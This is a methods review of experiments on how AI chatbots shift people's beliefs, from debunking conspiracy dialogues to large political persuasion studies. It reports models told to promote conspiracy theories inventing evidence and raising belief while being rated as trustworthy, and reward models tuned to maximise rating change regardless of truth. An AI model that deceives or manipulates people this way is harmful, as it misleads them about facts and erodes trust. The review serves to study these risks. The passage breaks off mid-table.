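Control groups differ in what they do between the two ratings, and this changes what the estimated effect means.

| What the control group does | What the difference between groups includes |
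| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Spending time with a chatbot, thinking about the topic, and the persuasive arguments |
| Chats about an unrelated subject | Thinking about the topic, and the persuasive arguments |
| Gets neutral information on the same topic | The persuasive arguments and how the chatbot delivers them |
| Reads the persuasive arguments as a fixed text | The back-and-forth and any tailoring to the person |

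*DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how AI models influence people's policy views, had its control group chat with a model about travel. Half of the study's twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, so using a chatbot for any purpose might have changed someone's opinion on those topics. If the control group had done nothing, that change would have counted as an effect of discussing the policy.

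With a control group that chats about something unrelated, we can't tell whether the arguments changed people's ratings or whether six minutes of thinking about the subject would have done the same. A neutral conversation on the same topic helps to settle this, but it is difficult to keep neutral. Walter's control chatbot was supposed to make people feel validated and "leave the conversation with stronger confidence in their chosen stance". If it made some people's views more extreme, that shift accounts for part of the 20-point gap.

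Comparing a conversation with a fixed text tests whether the conversation adds anything. Argyle (2025) found that AI messages changed attitudes compared with a control group, but that tailored messages and interaction with the AI had little more effect than a single generic message. A researcher who had compared the conversation only with the generic message might have concluded that the AI barely persuaded anyone.

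Some experiments use more than one control condition. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues recruited 1,224 Americans who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory and randomly assigned each to a debunking conversation or one of two control conditions. Comparing the debunking group with each control group shows whether the estimated effect depends on the choice of control.

Readers should also check what a study means by "control". In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 British adults were randomly assigned to groups given different information about a chatbot, then talked with it as it argued for a policy. The control group was told nothing beforehand and moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Because this group also talked with the chatbot, the 12.6 is a raw change, like the changes on debunkbot.com. The experiment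 does estimate the effect of the information well.

### Does the first rating change the second?

Asking people for a rating may affect the rating they give later, either because they want to look consistent or because the first question sets them thinking about the subject. The control group doesn't fully solve this, because a wish to look consistent would have more effect on people whose views the chatbot had changed than on people with no reason to change their answer.

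Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran the same experiments with and without a first rating to test whether it changes the results. Across six studies, the two designs tended to give the same results, and many researchers have since cited the paper to justify taking a first rating.

Jordan and colleagues repeated the test with 13,163 people and found that taking an earlier measurement shrank the estimated effects by 20% on average (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In one experiment, researchers told some people that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the US federal budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raised support for foreign aid by 0.111 among participants from the survey platform Prolific who gave only one rating, and by 0.068 among those who had also given one beforehand. Putting more questions between the two ratings didn't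 reduce the shrinkage and, if anything, slightly increased it.

The larger study is better placed to detect a distortion of this size, so its result deserves more weight. Jordan and colleagues still recommend a first rating for most studies, because it reduces random error by so much. Whether that's a good trade depends on how large the study is. Suppose the true effect is 10 points, ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 25, and each group has 200 people. Without a first rating, the standard error is 2.5 points. With a first rating that correlates at 0.8 with the second, the standard error is 1.5, but the estimate is also 2 points too small on average. The typical total error is

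√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5

Collecting a first rating makes the estimate more accurate in a smaller study and less accurate in a larger one. For a true effect of 3 points, designs with and without the first rating are equally accurate at about 2,200 people per group.

The known error makes persuasion look weaker than it is, but it isn't clear that the 20% applies to conversations with AI. Jordan and colleagues tested brief pieces of information and changes in question wording. A long exchange might overcome people's wish to be consistent, or make them more aware of it. In some AI studies, leaving out the first rating would also change the conversation, because Walter's chatbots and the one used by Costello, Pennycook and Rand received the participant's initial position beforehand.

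### Answering to please the researchers

Demand effects are a more obvious worry in AI persuasion studies. A participant rates a claim, a chatbot argues against it for several minutes, and the participant then rates it again. Participants in this group can easily guess what the researchers are looking for, while those in a control group who chatted about travel don't get the same hint.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, reran five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random subset what the researchers expected to find. On average, this did not change the results. When they also offered participants money to answer as the researchers expected, effects sometimes shifted in that direction, but there was still no detectable difference across the experiments combined.

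De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately created demand to put limits on its effect. If researchers push some participants towards a high answer and others towards a low one, the answer people would give without pressure should lie between the two. Across 11 standard tasks, these bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or about 3 points out of 100 if belief ratings have a standard deviation of 25. Demand of that size couldn't explain a 12-point shift, but it could matter for an effect of 2 or 3 points.

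More recent work on experimenter demand is also mostly reassuring. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* (Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could use demand to manufacture a result. Even strong pressure did not remove or reverse the effects tested, though in the larger online samples it could create a small effect where there was none. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review, concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

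One objection to the early survey evidence is that participants may have ignored the hints because they weren't paying much attention. *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a blog post, discusses this reading of Mummolo and Peterson's result and attributes the reading to Sood. The objection matters for AI studies because people who have to write replies to a chatbot probably pay more attention than people who skim a paragraph, and so are more likely to notice the study's purpose. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants in a set of experiments on persuading voters even knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them.

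Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment gives some direct evidence on whether people who talk to a chatbot change their ratings mainly to go along with the study. One group saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its persuasive aim. If people were mainly going along with the study, knowing the desired direction should have made them move more, but their average shift was 6.3 points, about half the control group's 12.6. A label saying only that the content was AI-generated made practically no difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everyone already knew.

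This counts against the simple explanation that participants try to please the chatbot's makers. But people who see such a card may reasonably conclude that the researchers hope they will resist, and so report less change. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr designed the experiment to test disclosure, not demand effects. Experiments that warn people about AI persuasion before the conversation, such as those in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), have the same ambiguity. To isolate demand effects, researchers would have to vary what participants think the researchers expect to find, while telling them all the same things about the chatbot.

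Researchers can also ask again without participants knowing that the question belongs to the same study. About a month after the Ukraine conversations, Walter invited people to what looked like an unrelated survey, with a different researcher's name, a new layout and extra questions. About 70% of the original participants took part, and the effect was still statistically significant. Anyone who had changed their ratings only out of politeness to the researchers would have had little reason to do so again in the second survey. This is better evidence against demand effects than the disclosure result, although it shares the first experiment's problem that the control chatbot wasn't neutral.

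### Who was persuaded?

Even a trustworthy average doesn't show whose minds changed. In the *Peer Review File* (2025) for the voter experiments, a referee asked for an analysis of people who had "switched", meaning that their rating crossed 50, arguing that moving from 100 to 98 is a small concession. Counting switchers seems like a way to find the people who were really persuaded.

In the invented example, though, 50 of the 200 people who started above a rating of 50 would have fallen below it in the second rating without talking to anyone. If a conversation lowered every rating by 10 points, 75 would have fallen below it. A control group would reveal the 25 extra switchers, but researchers couldn't tell from the ratings which 25 of the 75 they were. Counting switchers also misses most of the persuasion, because the conversation moved all 200 people and most of them stayed above 50.

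Researchers can estimate average effects for smaller groups, for example by comparing treated and control participants who started above 80. They can also compare the spread of the second ratings in the treated and control groups. If the conversation moved everyone by the same amount, the spread should be about the same in both groups, so a clear difference means that some people moved more than others, though it doesn't show which people did.

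Putting each person through both conditions lets researchers compare people with themselves, but the first condition can affect answers in the second, which is called carryover. Researchers often run a statistical test for carryover and, if they find none, combine the two rounds. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, show that this is unsafe. They took real data from an experiment with a three-point scale and subtracted 0.2 points from the second answers of people who had seen the conditions in one of the two orders. The test still detected no carryover, even though the combined estimate was now biased. With persuasive conversations, carryover is almost certain, because participants can't unhear the chatbot's arguments.

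## Dialogues that lowered belief in conspiracy theories

The experiments behind debunkbot.com had a control group, unlike the website itself. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested the popular view in psychology that people believe conspiracy theories because doing so meets a need, such as for certainty or control, and that evidence therefore can't change their minds. They suspected that earlier debunking had failed because it was too general. Two people who think NASA faked the moon landings may have different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may address neither. A language model can respond to the reasons a particular person gives.

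### Rating a theory of one's own

In the first experiment, in January 2024, American adults rated 15 popular conspiracy theories. They then described, in their own words, one they found credible and explained why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a one-sentence claim, which the participant rated from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers excluded people who rated their claim below 50 and people whose view the model had summarised inaccurately.

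The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the remaining participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. They instructed the model to talk participants out of the theory, and included each participant's reasons for believing it and starting rating in the prompt. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the same sentence again. The other 40% had a similar conversation about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred dogs or cats. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

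In the original 2024 analysis, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points compared with the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). A second experiment left out the list of 15 theories, in case reading it had made people more inclined to report a belief, and stopped participants from pasting in text. The original analysis estimated a drop of 12.3 points in that experiment (10.1 to 14.7).

Regression to the mean explains little of the drop in belief. According to the original figures, the control group's average rating fell by about 1% of its starting value in the first experiment and 3% in the second, compared with 21% and 19% in the treatment groups. Participants gave both ratings within a session of about half an hour, so most of the fluctuation that would make ratings differ from day to day probably affected both alike.

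The 20% reduction that news reports often quote is relative to the starting value, so a fall from 80 to 64 counts as 20%. Most participants still believed their theory afterwards. The Decoder's *Tailored AI counter evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds* reports that average belief stayed above 60. In the original analysis of the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group ended below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group.

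Participants chose their own theory, so the experiment tested beliefs they actually held. But writing out the reasons for a belief might itself change how people rate it. To check, Costello, Pennycook and Rand looked at 303 people whose own theory closely matched one of the 15 they had rated before explaining anything. The conversation lowered those ratings too, by 12.0 points in the original analysis.

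### The 2026 correction

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an editorial expression of concern, a formal warning about possible problems with a paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper and the published analysis code applied the screening criteria inconsistently, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The researchers told *Science* that their corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and the journal began evaluating them.

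On 29 September 2026 the researchers added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The corrected samples are 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. Their 2024 manuscript listed 774 and 1,553, a total of 2,327, but its abstract gave the total as 2,190. Of the 2,094 people in the corrected samples, 2,044 rated their theory both before and after the conversation. The revised abstract still reports a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The estimates of 16.8 and 12.3 points, and their intervals, come from the uncorrected version.

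The extraneous rows could have distorted the results more than the inconsistent screening. The screening used answers people gave before random assignment, so a stricter or looser screen changes which people the estimate describes but keeps the two groups comparable. The extraneous rows don't correspond to real participants, and enough of them could bias an average or make it look more precise than it is.

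Other evidence doesn't depend on this dataset. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### Retests, other theories and intentions

Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants in the first experiment to rate their belief in their theory again after 10 days and after 2 months. In the original analysis, the treatment group's average stayed within a point of its level right after the conversation. Ratings lowered out of politeness would probably have risen again by then.

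Nearly a third of participants had dropped out by the two-month retest, in similar proportions in both groups. Dropouts from the treatment group had started with beliefs much like everyone else's, but the conversation may not have affected them equally. The researchers therefore assumed that missing participants had returned to their starting belief, and still estimated an effect of 12.7 points. However, they described the missing group as 14% of participants, which is closer to the dropout at 10 days. If the effect was 16.8 points among people who stayed, and the whole missing third had reverted, the average effect at two months would be about 11 points.

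The conversations also reduced belief in theories that participants had not discussed. In the original analysis, the treatment group's average belief in the other popular theories fell by 3.05 points, while the control group's rose by 1.64. Two months later, the treatment group's belief was still 2.46 points below its starting level. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, ratings fell by 9.39 points in the treatment group and 3.32 in the control group. The control group's fall looks like regression to the mean, and subtracting it leaves an effect of about 6 points from the conversation.

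In the second experiment, the treatment group also reported stronger intentions to unfollow or ignore social media accounts that promoted their theory, and to ignore or argue with people who believed it. Both original effects were about 0.4 standard deviations. Intentions to join a protest in support of the theory didn't change detectably, but few people had wanted to protest beforehand.

The researchers also tried to measure an actual choice by asking participants whether they wanted to sign a petition against their theory. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the petitions, and many of them didn't oppose the theory. One participant who thought the government was hiding aliens got a petition for more transparency about aliens. Crowd workers checked 404 of the petitions, and a majority judged only 199 to be against the theory, so the researchers dropped the measure.

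### People who believed something true

Some conspiracies really happened, such as MK Ultra, a secret CIA programme of experiments on people. If the conversations lowered belief in true and false theories alike, the fall in ratings would show only that GPT-4 Turbo could talk people out of their beliefs.

About 1.2% of participants in the second experiment, fewer than 20 people, named a true conspiracy. In the original analysis, the conversation raised their belief by 6.5 points, with a 95% interval from −39 to 52, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Costello, Pennycook and Rand also report that this effect differed from the effect on other theories by about 21 points, with an interval from 8 to 33. That interval is oddly narrow given how imprecise the estimate for true conspiracies is, and with so few people, the difference is weak evidence that the model did not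 lower belief in true conspiracies.

The first experiment's opening questionnaire included three true conspiracies alongside the 15 false ones, so it could also test whether the treatment helped participants tell the two apart. After the conversation, the treatment group did this slightly better than the control group, by 1.46 points, but the original interval (−0.04 to 2.95) just includes zero.

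A check of GPT-4 Turbo's claims provides better evidence that people moved towards the truth. A professional fact-checker assessed 128 claims from a set of representative conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. Nearly all of the theories were also false, so a fall in participants' belief ratings usually meant their beliefs had become more accurate.

### What made the conversations work

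The control groups chatted about unrelated subjects, so thinking about the theory for eight minutes may alone have been enough to weaken belief in it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand addressed this in *Just the facts* (2025), which tested eight versions of the debunking conversation with 1,297 people. In some versions the researchers told participants that the AI aimed to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. In others the model kept its answers short, or gave factual information without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief fell in all of these versions.

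The dialogues failed to lower belief in only one version, in which the model tried to persuade people without presenting any counterevidence. These participants still discussed their theory with an AI that was trying to change their minds, so neither the time spent on the subject nor the pressure to agree was enough. But the versions averaged at most about 160 people each, so the researchers could have missed a small effect.

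When the researchers asked participants what had persuaded them, those who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-focused approach. Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to give that answer even if it were false, but the experiment suggests that the participants were right.

People might also defer to an AI because they think it is well informed or impartial. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 955 people. Belief fell whether participants thought they were talking to a machine or a person (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*). Rand told Nieman Lab that politeness didn't seem to be essential either. When the researchers told the model to skip rapport-building and just present the facts, it worked as well as before.

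Other experiments applied the method to particular kinds of theory. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Some had a conversation tailored to their evidence, and others had one tailored to their values. The comparison groups either had a control conversation or read a simple statement that their claim was incorrect. Both tailored conversations lowered confidence in the claims more than either comparison did, and their effects did not differ significantly.

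The simple statement is a useful comparison because it makes the researchers' view obvious. If participants had lowered their ratings only to please the researchers, the statement should have lowered ratings about as much as the conversation did. Ratings fell most among the most convinced participants, but regression to the mean also produces that pattern, so their falls are meaningful only when compared with those of equally convinced people in the control group.

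In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue against the theory each participant believed. Belief fell substantially compared with both control conditions. Participants who initially viewed Jews unfavourably also came to view them more favourably.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, when the scarcity of facts might have hampered a model. Five-turn conversations lowered belief in conspiracy theories about the attack by 0.38 standard deviations, much less than the original estimates of 1.15 and 0.79 from the first two experiments. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes this line of work as countering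 theories before they become entrenched.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand took part in several of these follow-ups, so the Dartmouth replications are a valuable check from outside the team. Together, the experiments make it hard to doubt that the conversations lower belief ratings. They also suggest that the model has to offer something that looks like evidence, but they don't test whether that evidence has to be true.

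### The same rating, moving the other way

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, an expanded version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept people whose starting rating of the theory was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. Participants then rated the theory again on the same scale. In the first, second and fourth experiments, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence.

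| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o without its usual safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first three rows come from separate experiments with 1,092, 814 and 818 people. The last three come from the fourth experiment, in which 1,272 people each talked to one of four models from different companies. In the first two experiments, arguing for a theory moved people about as far as arguing against it. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the participants' theories as false and 2% as true, so almost all the upward shifts were away from the truth.

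These are raw changes, because there was no control group that had an unrelated conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues justify this by noting that beliefs in the control groups of earlier experiments had hardly changed. Random assignment still allows a comparison between the two sides, and only the persuasion could have caused a difference between them. In the first experiment, the change in belief was about 26 points higher among people who heard the case for their theory than among people who heard the case against it.

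The split of the 26 points between the two sides is less certain. Let d be the number of points ratings would have risen with no persuasion, with a negative d meaning a fall. Arguing for the theory then raises ratings by 13.6 − d, and arguing against it lowers them by 12.1 + d. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points, the effects are 15.6 and 10.1. If they would have risen by 2, the effects are 11.6 and 14.1. The finding that arguing for the theory raises belief is therefore secure, but it works as well as arguing against the theory only if d is close to zero.

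The averages also don't show how often each kind of argument produced large or small changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more in the intended direction, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced small shifts. It may be easier to convince people that a conspiracy theory has some truth to it than to make them certain of it, or the truth may have an advantage when someone changes their mind completely.

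### Rated well for misleading people

Participants' ratings of the model did not reveal that it was misleading them. In the first experiment, people rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the conspiracy theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They also said that it gave them more new information and seemed more collaborative when it argued for the theory, and they judged it about equally unbiased in both cases. The second experiment gave similar results. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that a model arguing for a theory seems friendlier because it supports something the participant already found partly credible.

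Their paper isn't entirely consistent about which model participants rated more highly. In one analysis that pools all four experiments, they preferred the model that argued against conspiracy theories, but the abstract and discussion describe the opposite. Either way, participants in the first two experiments thought better of a model that was making things up, so asking people to rate the arguments they heard is a poor way to find out whether those arguments were good.

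After the second rating, everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then rebutted the false claims one by one in another conversation with them. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points from its peak and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

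One participant in the second experiment initially gave a rating of 49 to the claim that the government sprays chemicals from planes to control people's behaviour. The rating rose to 99 after GPT-4o argued for the claim with fabricated evidence, then fell to 10 after the correction. This swing was unusually large, but it shows that researchers can learn little from a single rating about how someone arrived at it.

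The correction combined a notice that the chatbot had misled people with a second conversation, so the rebuttals may not explain all of its effect. People who have just learned that a chatbot misled them have good reason to discount everything it told them, and they can also guess what the researchers hope to hear. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against their theory also had the corrective conversation, and their belief stayed lower. The second conversation therefore doesn't simply return everyone to their original level of belief.

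### True statements and false conclusions

In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The model still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against a conspiracy theory, but raised it by only 4.6 when arguing for one. Part of the reason was that the model failed to support the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it ended up arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts.

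The researchers grouped each experiment's conversations by the average accuracy of the model's claims. Even in the most accurate quarter, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. A model can mention a suspicious coincidence without giving the ordinary explanation, or place two true facts side by side so that one seems to have caused the other. A fact-checker who checked the claims one at a time would find little to object to.

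The fact-check of the 2024 conversations found that 127 of 128 claims were true. This rules out an argument built on invented claims, but not one that misleads by selecting true ones. The reason to think GPT-4 Turbo wasn't misleading people is that its conclusions were also correct. Researchers need to check both the claims and the conclusions, and neither check uses the participants' ratings.

The fourth experiment showed how much this depends on the model. In the group where OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was instructed to support conspiracy theories, it argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Only 3.6% of its claims in that group were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. A study that used only GPT-5.2 would have found that AI persuasion strongly favours the truth.

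### When belief and intentions come apart

The fourth experiment also asked people to write an imaginary social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to post it. On this measure, arguing against a theory had a much larger effect than arguing for it. After conversations against a theory, the proportion of people who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 or Gemini 3 Pro argued for a theory, the proportion who would post in support of it rose by 4 to 9 points, and none of those increases was statistically significant.

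Costello, Pelrine and colleagues take this as evidence against demand effects, which they think should have been equally strong for beliefs and for sharing. But the effects may not be equally strong, because many people would be much more embarrassed to tell a researcher that they'd spread a conspiracy theory than to say that they find one plausible. The researchers similarly explain the result by saying that people are more cautious about what they share in public than about what they privately believe.

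Conversations against a theory also reduced people's intention to share it even when their belief in it hadn't fallen. In the 2024 experiments, participants reported that they believed their theory less and now intended to unfollow people who promoted it. Those intentions don't confirm that their belief changed, because a conversation can make people warier of being associated with a theory without making them think it less likely.

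### Did people think it through?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand inferred that participants had seriously considered the AI's arguments and internalised them, because the lower ratings lasted two months and extended to other conspiracy theories. They relied on a well-known theory of persuasion that distinguishes a "central route", where people weigh the arguments, from a "peripheral route", where superficial cues or emotional appeals sway them. Changes by the central route tend to last longer.

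The 2026 results undercut half of this inference. When a model argued for a conspiracy theory, belief in other conspiracy theories rose, just as it fell when the model argued against one. This spillover therefore occurs whether the arguments are good or bad. People may be working out the implications of what they learned, or their general attitude to official accounts may just have shifted.

The durability of the change is also some evidence that beliefs changed, but a shift in people's answers can last even when no one has given them an argument. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiments, software swapped people's answers to political questions, and part of the resulting change was still there a week later. That shift had shrunk within the week, though, whereas the change in conspiracy beliefs hardly shrank over two months.

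*Just the facts* provides better evidence that participants were thinking about what they read, because the conversation failed when the model tried to persuade them without counterevidence. If a confident tone had been enough, that version should have worked. Trust also played a part. In the 2024 experiments, people who trusted generative AI more tended to change their minds more, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that such people moved further in whichever direction the model argued. That needn't be a failure of reasoning, since it is reasonable for someone who can't check a claim during a short chat to give more weight to a source they trust.

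The original inference could therefore be right about the participants without showing that they had good reasons for changing their minds. The central route describes how a person processes an argument, and the argument itself may be bad. Someone who reads invented evidence, thinks hard about it and raises their rating may be reasoning well from what they were told.

Persuasion based on true claims might last longer than persuasion based on false ones, because people may later look the claims up, and invented facts should hold up less well than real ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues couldn't test this because they corrected everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory before those participants left.

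## Delayed retests and large political persuasion experiments

In a delayed retest, researchers ask people to rate the same belief again days, weeks or months later. In these retests, political opinions mostly drift back after a conversation with a chatbot, but the drop in conspiracy beliefs that Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured was almost as large two months later.

A delayed retest can provide evidence against politeness as an explanation, as Walter's follow-up survey did. It also shows whether an effect lasts once the chatbot's points are no longer fresher in the person's mind than their own objections. But an effect that has disappeared after a month could still have been real at first, because people can be persuaded by an argument and then forget it.

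### The share of an effect that lasts

The usual summary of a retest is the share of the effect that persists:

share remaining = later treatment effect ÷ immediate treatment effect

Both effects are differences between treated and control participants. They should be calculated from the same people, because otherwise the ratio reflects changes in who responded as well as decay.

Suppose a conversation moves people by 10 points at first, with a standard error of 1, and the effect a month later is 4 points, with a standard error of 1.5. The share remaining is 40%. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the share is roughly

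(1/10) × √(1.5² + 0.4² × 1²) = 0.155

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 10% to 70%. The later effect is clearly above zero, but the immediate effect could have almost disappeared or mostly lasted. The errors are usually correlated because the same people give both ratings, but even a correlation of 0.5 only narrows the interval to 14–66%. The ratio is even less stable when the immediate effect is small.

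The result also depends on which answers researchers retest. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, with no sign that the conversations could make people more confident. If researchers retest only which side people take, they would miss that someone may have returned to their old side but hold the view less firmly.

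### Dropouts, events and memory

Some participants never answer the second survey. Random assignment makes the treated and control groups similar at the start, but they won't stay similar if different kinds of people drop out of each. If participants who found the chatbot annoying skip the follow-up, the remaining responses will make it look more persuasive than it was.

As a precaution, researchers commonly assume that everyone who dropped out went back to their first rating. Costello, Pennycook and Rand did this too. In the example above, suppose 80% of each group took the retest and the effect among them was 4 points. The assumed effect among the missing 20% is zero, so the estimate for everyone is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points.

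This estimate is cautious, but the true effect could be lower, since some of the missing people may have moved away from the chatbot's position. A strict lower limit would assume that every missing treated participant would have given the least favourable answer and every missing control participant the most favourable. With 20% missing from each group on a 100-point scale, the strict limits are about −17 and +23 points, which is too wide a range to be useful.

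Events between the two surveys can also change people's views. A control group lives through the same events, so a scandal that lowers everyone's opinion of a politician won't look like an effect of the chatbot. But the scandal can still shrink the difference between the groups, for example by pushing nearly everyone to the bottom of the scale. During an election campaign, participants also keep hearing the other side's arguments, so the share of the effect that remains after a month depends partly on what they heard that month and might differ in a quieter one.

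Participants who remember their last answer may repeat it to be consistent, which would make an effect look more durable than it is. This is a bigger worry after a day than after several months. The students in Wolfe and Williams's experiments were already poor at recalling their old ratings after two months.

After a correction lowers belief in a false claim, the belief can rise again as people forget the correction while the claim still feels familiar. This is called belief regression. Unlike regression to the mean, it affects only people who heard the correction, so comparing them with a control group doesn't remove it. When Costello and colleagues corrected participants who had heard a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory, belief in the theory fell below its starting level within the session, but a rating taken minutes later can't show whether it stayed there.

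### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the experiments with 76,977 participants cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and reported them in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they conducted three studies of British adults, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements of a political position, talked with a model instructed to argue for that position, and rated the statements again. They could collect their fee after two turns, but conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the groups' average second ratings.

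Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of talking with it. Conversation moved people further than the message did, by 2.94 points with GPT-4o (41% more) and 3.60 points with GPT-4.5 (52% more). Argyle had found little benefit from interaction, but a difference of 3 points is easy to miss in a smaller sample.

The researchers retested people from the first study a month later. GPT-4o kept 36% of its immediate effect for one set of conversations and 42% for the other. This is good evidence that the conversations did more than produce polite answers, but the retest covered only GPT-4o, and the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions came in the later studies.

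In each set of conversations, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after random assignment but before giving a second rating, and there was some sign that the dropout rate differed between conditions. When Hackenburg and colleagues used those people's first ratings in place of the missing second ones, their main results hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because treating 3.5% of people as unmoved would only reduce a 10-point effect to about 9.7 points.

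The studies were mainly about what makes a model persuasive. Adapting arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. In one method, they used 56,283 conversations to train a "reward model" that predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's belief rating. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted change. In the other method, supervised fine-tuning, they trained a model to imitate conversations that had been persuasive.

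The researchers checked accuracy by having a model with web search assess 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a subset, its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but most changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
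| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open-source models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (open-source models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

The instruction to use facts also reduced accuracy. With it, 62% of the March 2025 GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

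In the last row of the table, adding more false claims didn't make the models more persuasive, which suggests that their persuasiveness didn't come from false claims. The number of claims seems to matter more, and models that make many claims also make more mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% in the average conversation. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about one.

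The reward model is a warning for anyone measuring belief change with ratings. It was used only to find replies that would move the rating, whether the reasons they gave for changing one's belief were true or false. In the open-source models, accuracy fell slightly as persuasion rose.

### Up to ten months later

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) retested participants after a longer delay in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. British participants discussed policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and the humans included crowd workers, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 of the 4,055 participants in the three attitude studies gave new ratings.

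| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect at retest (95% interval) | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
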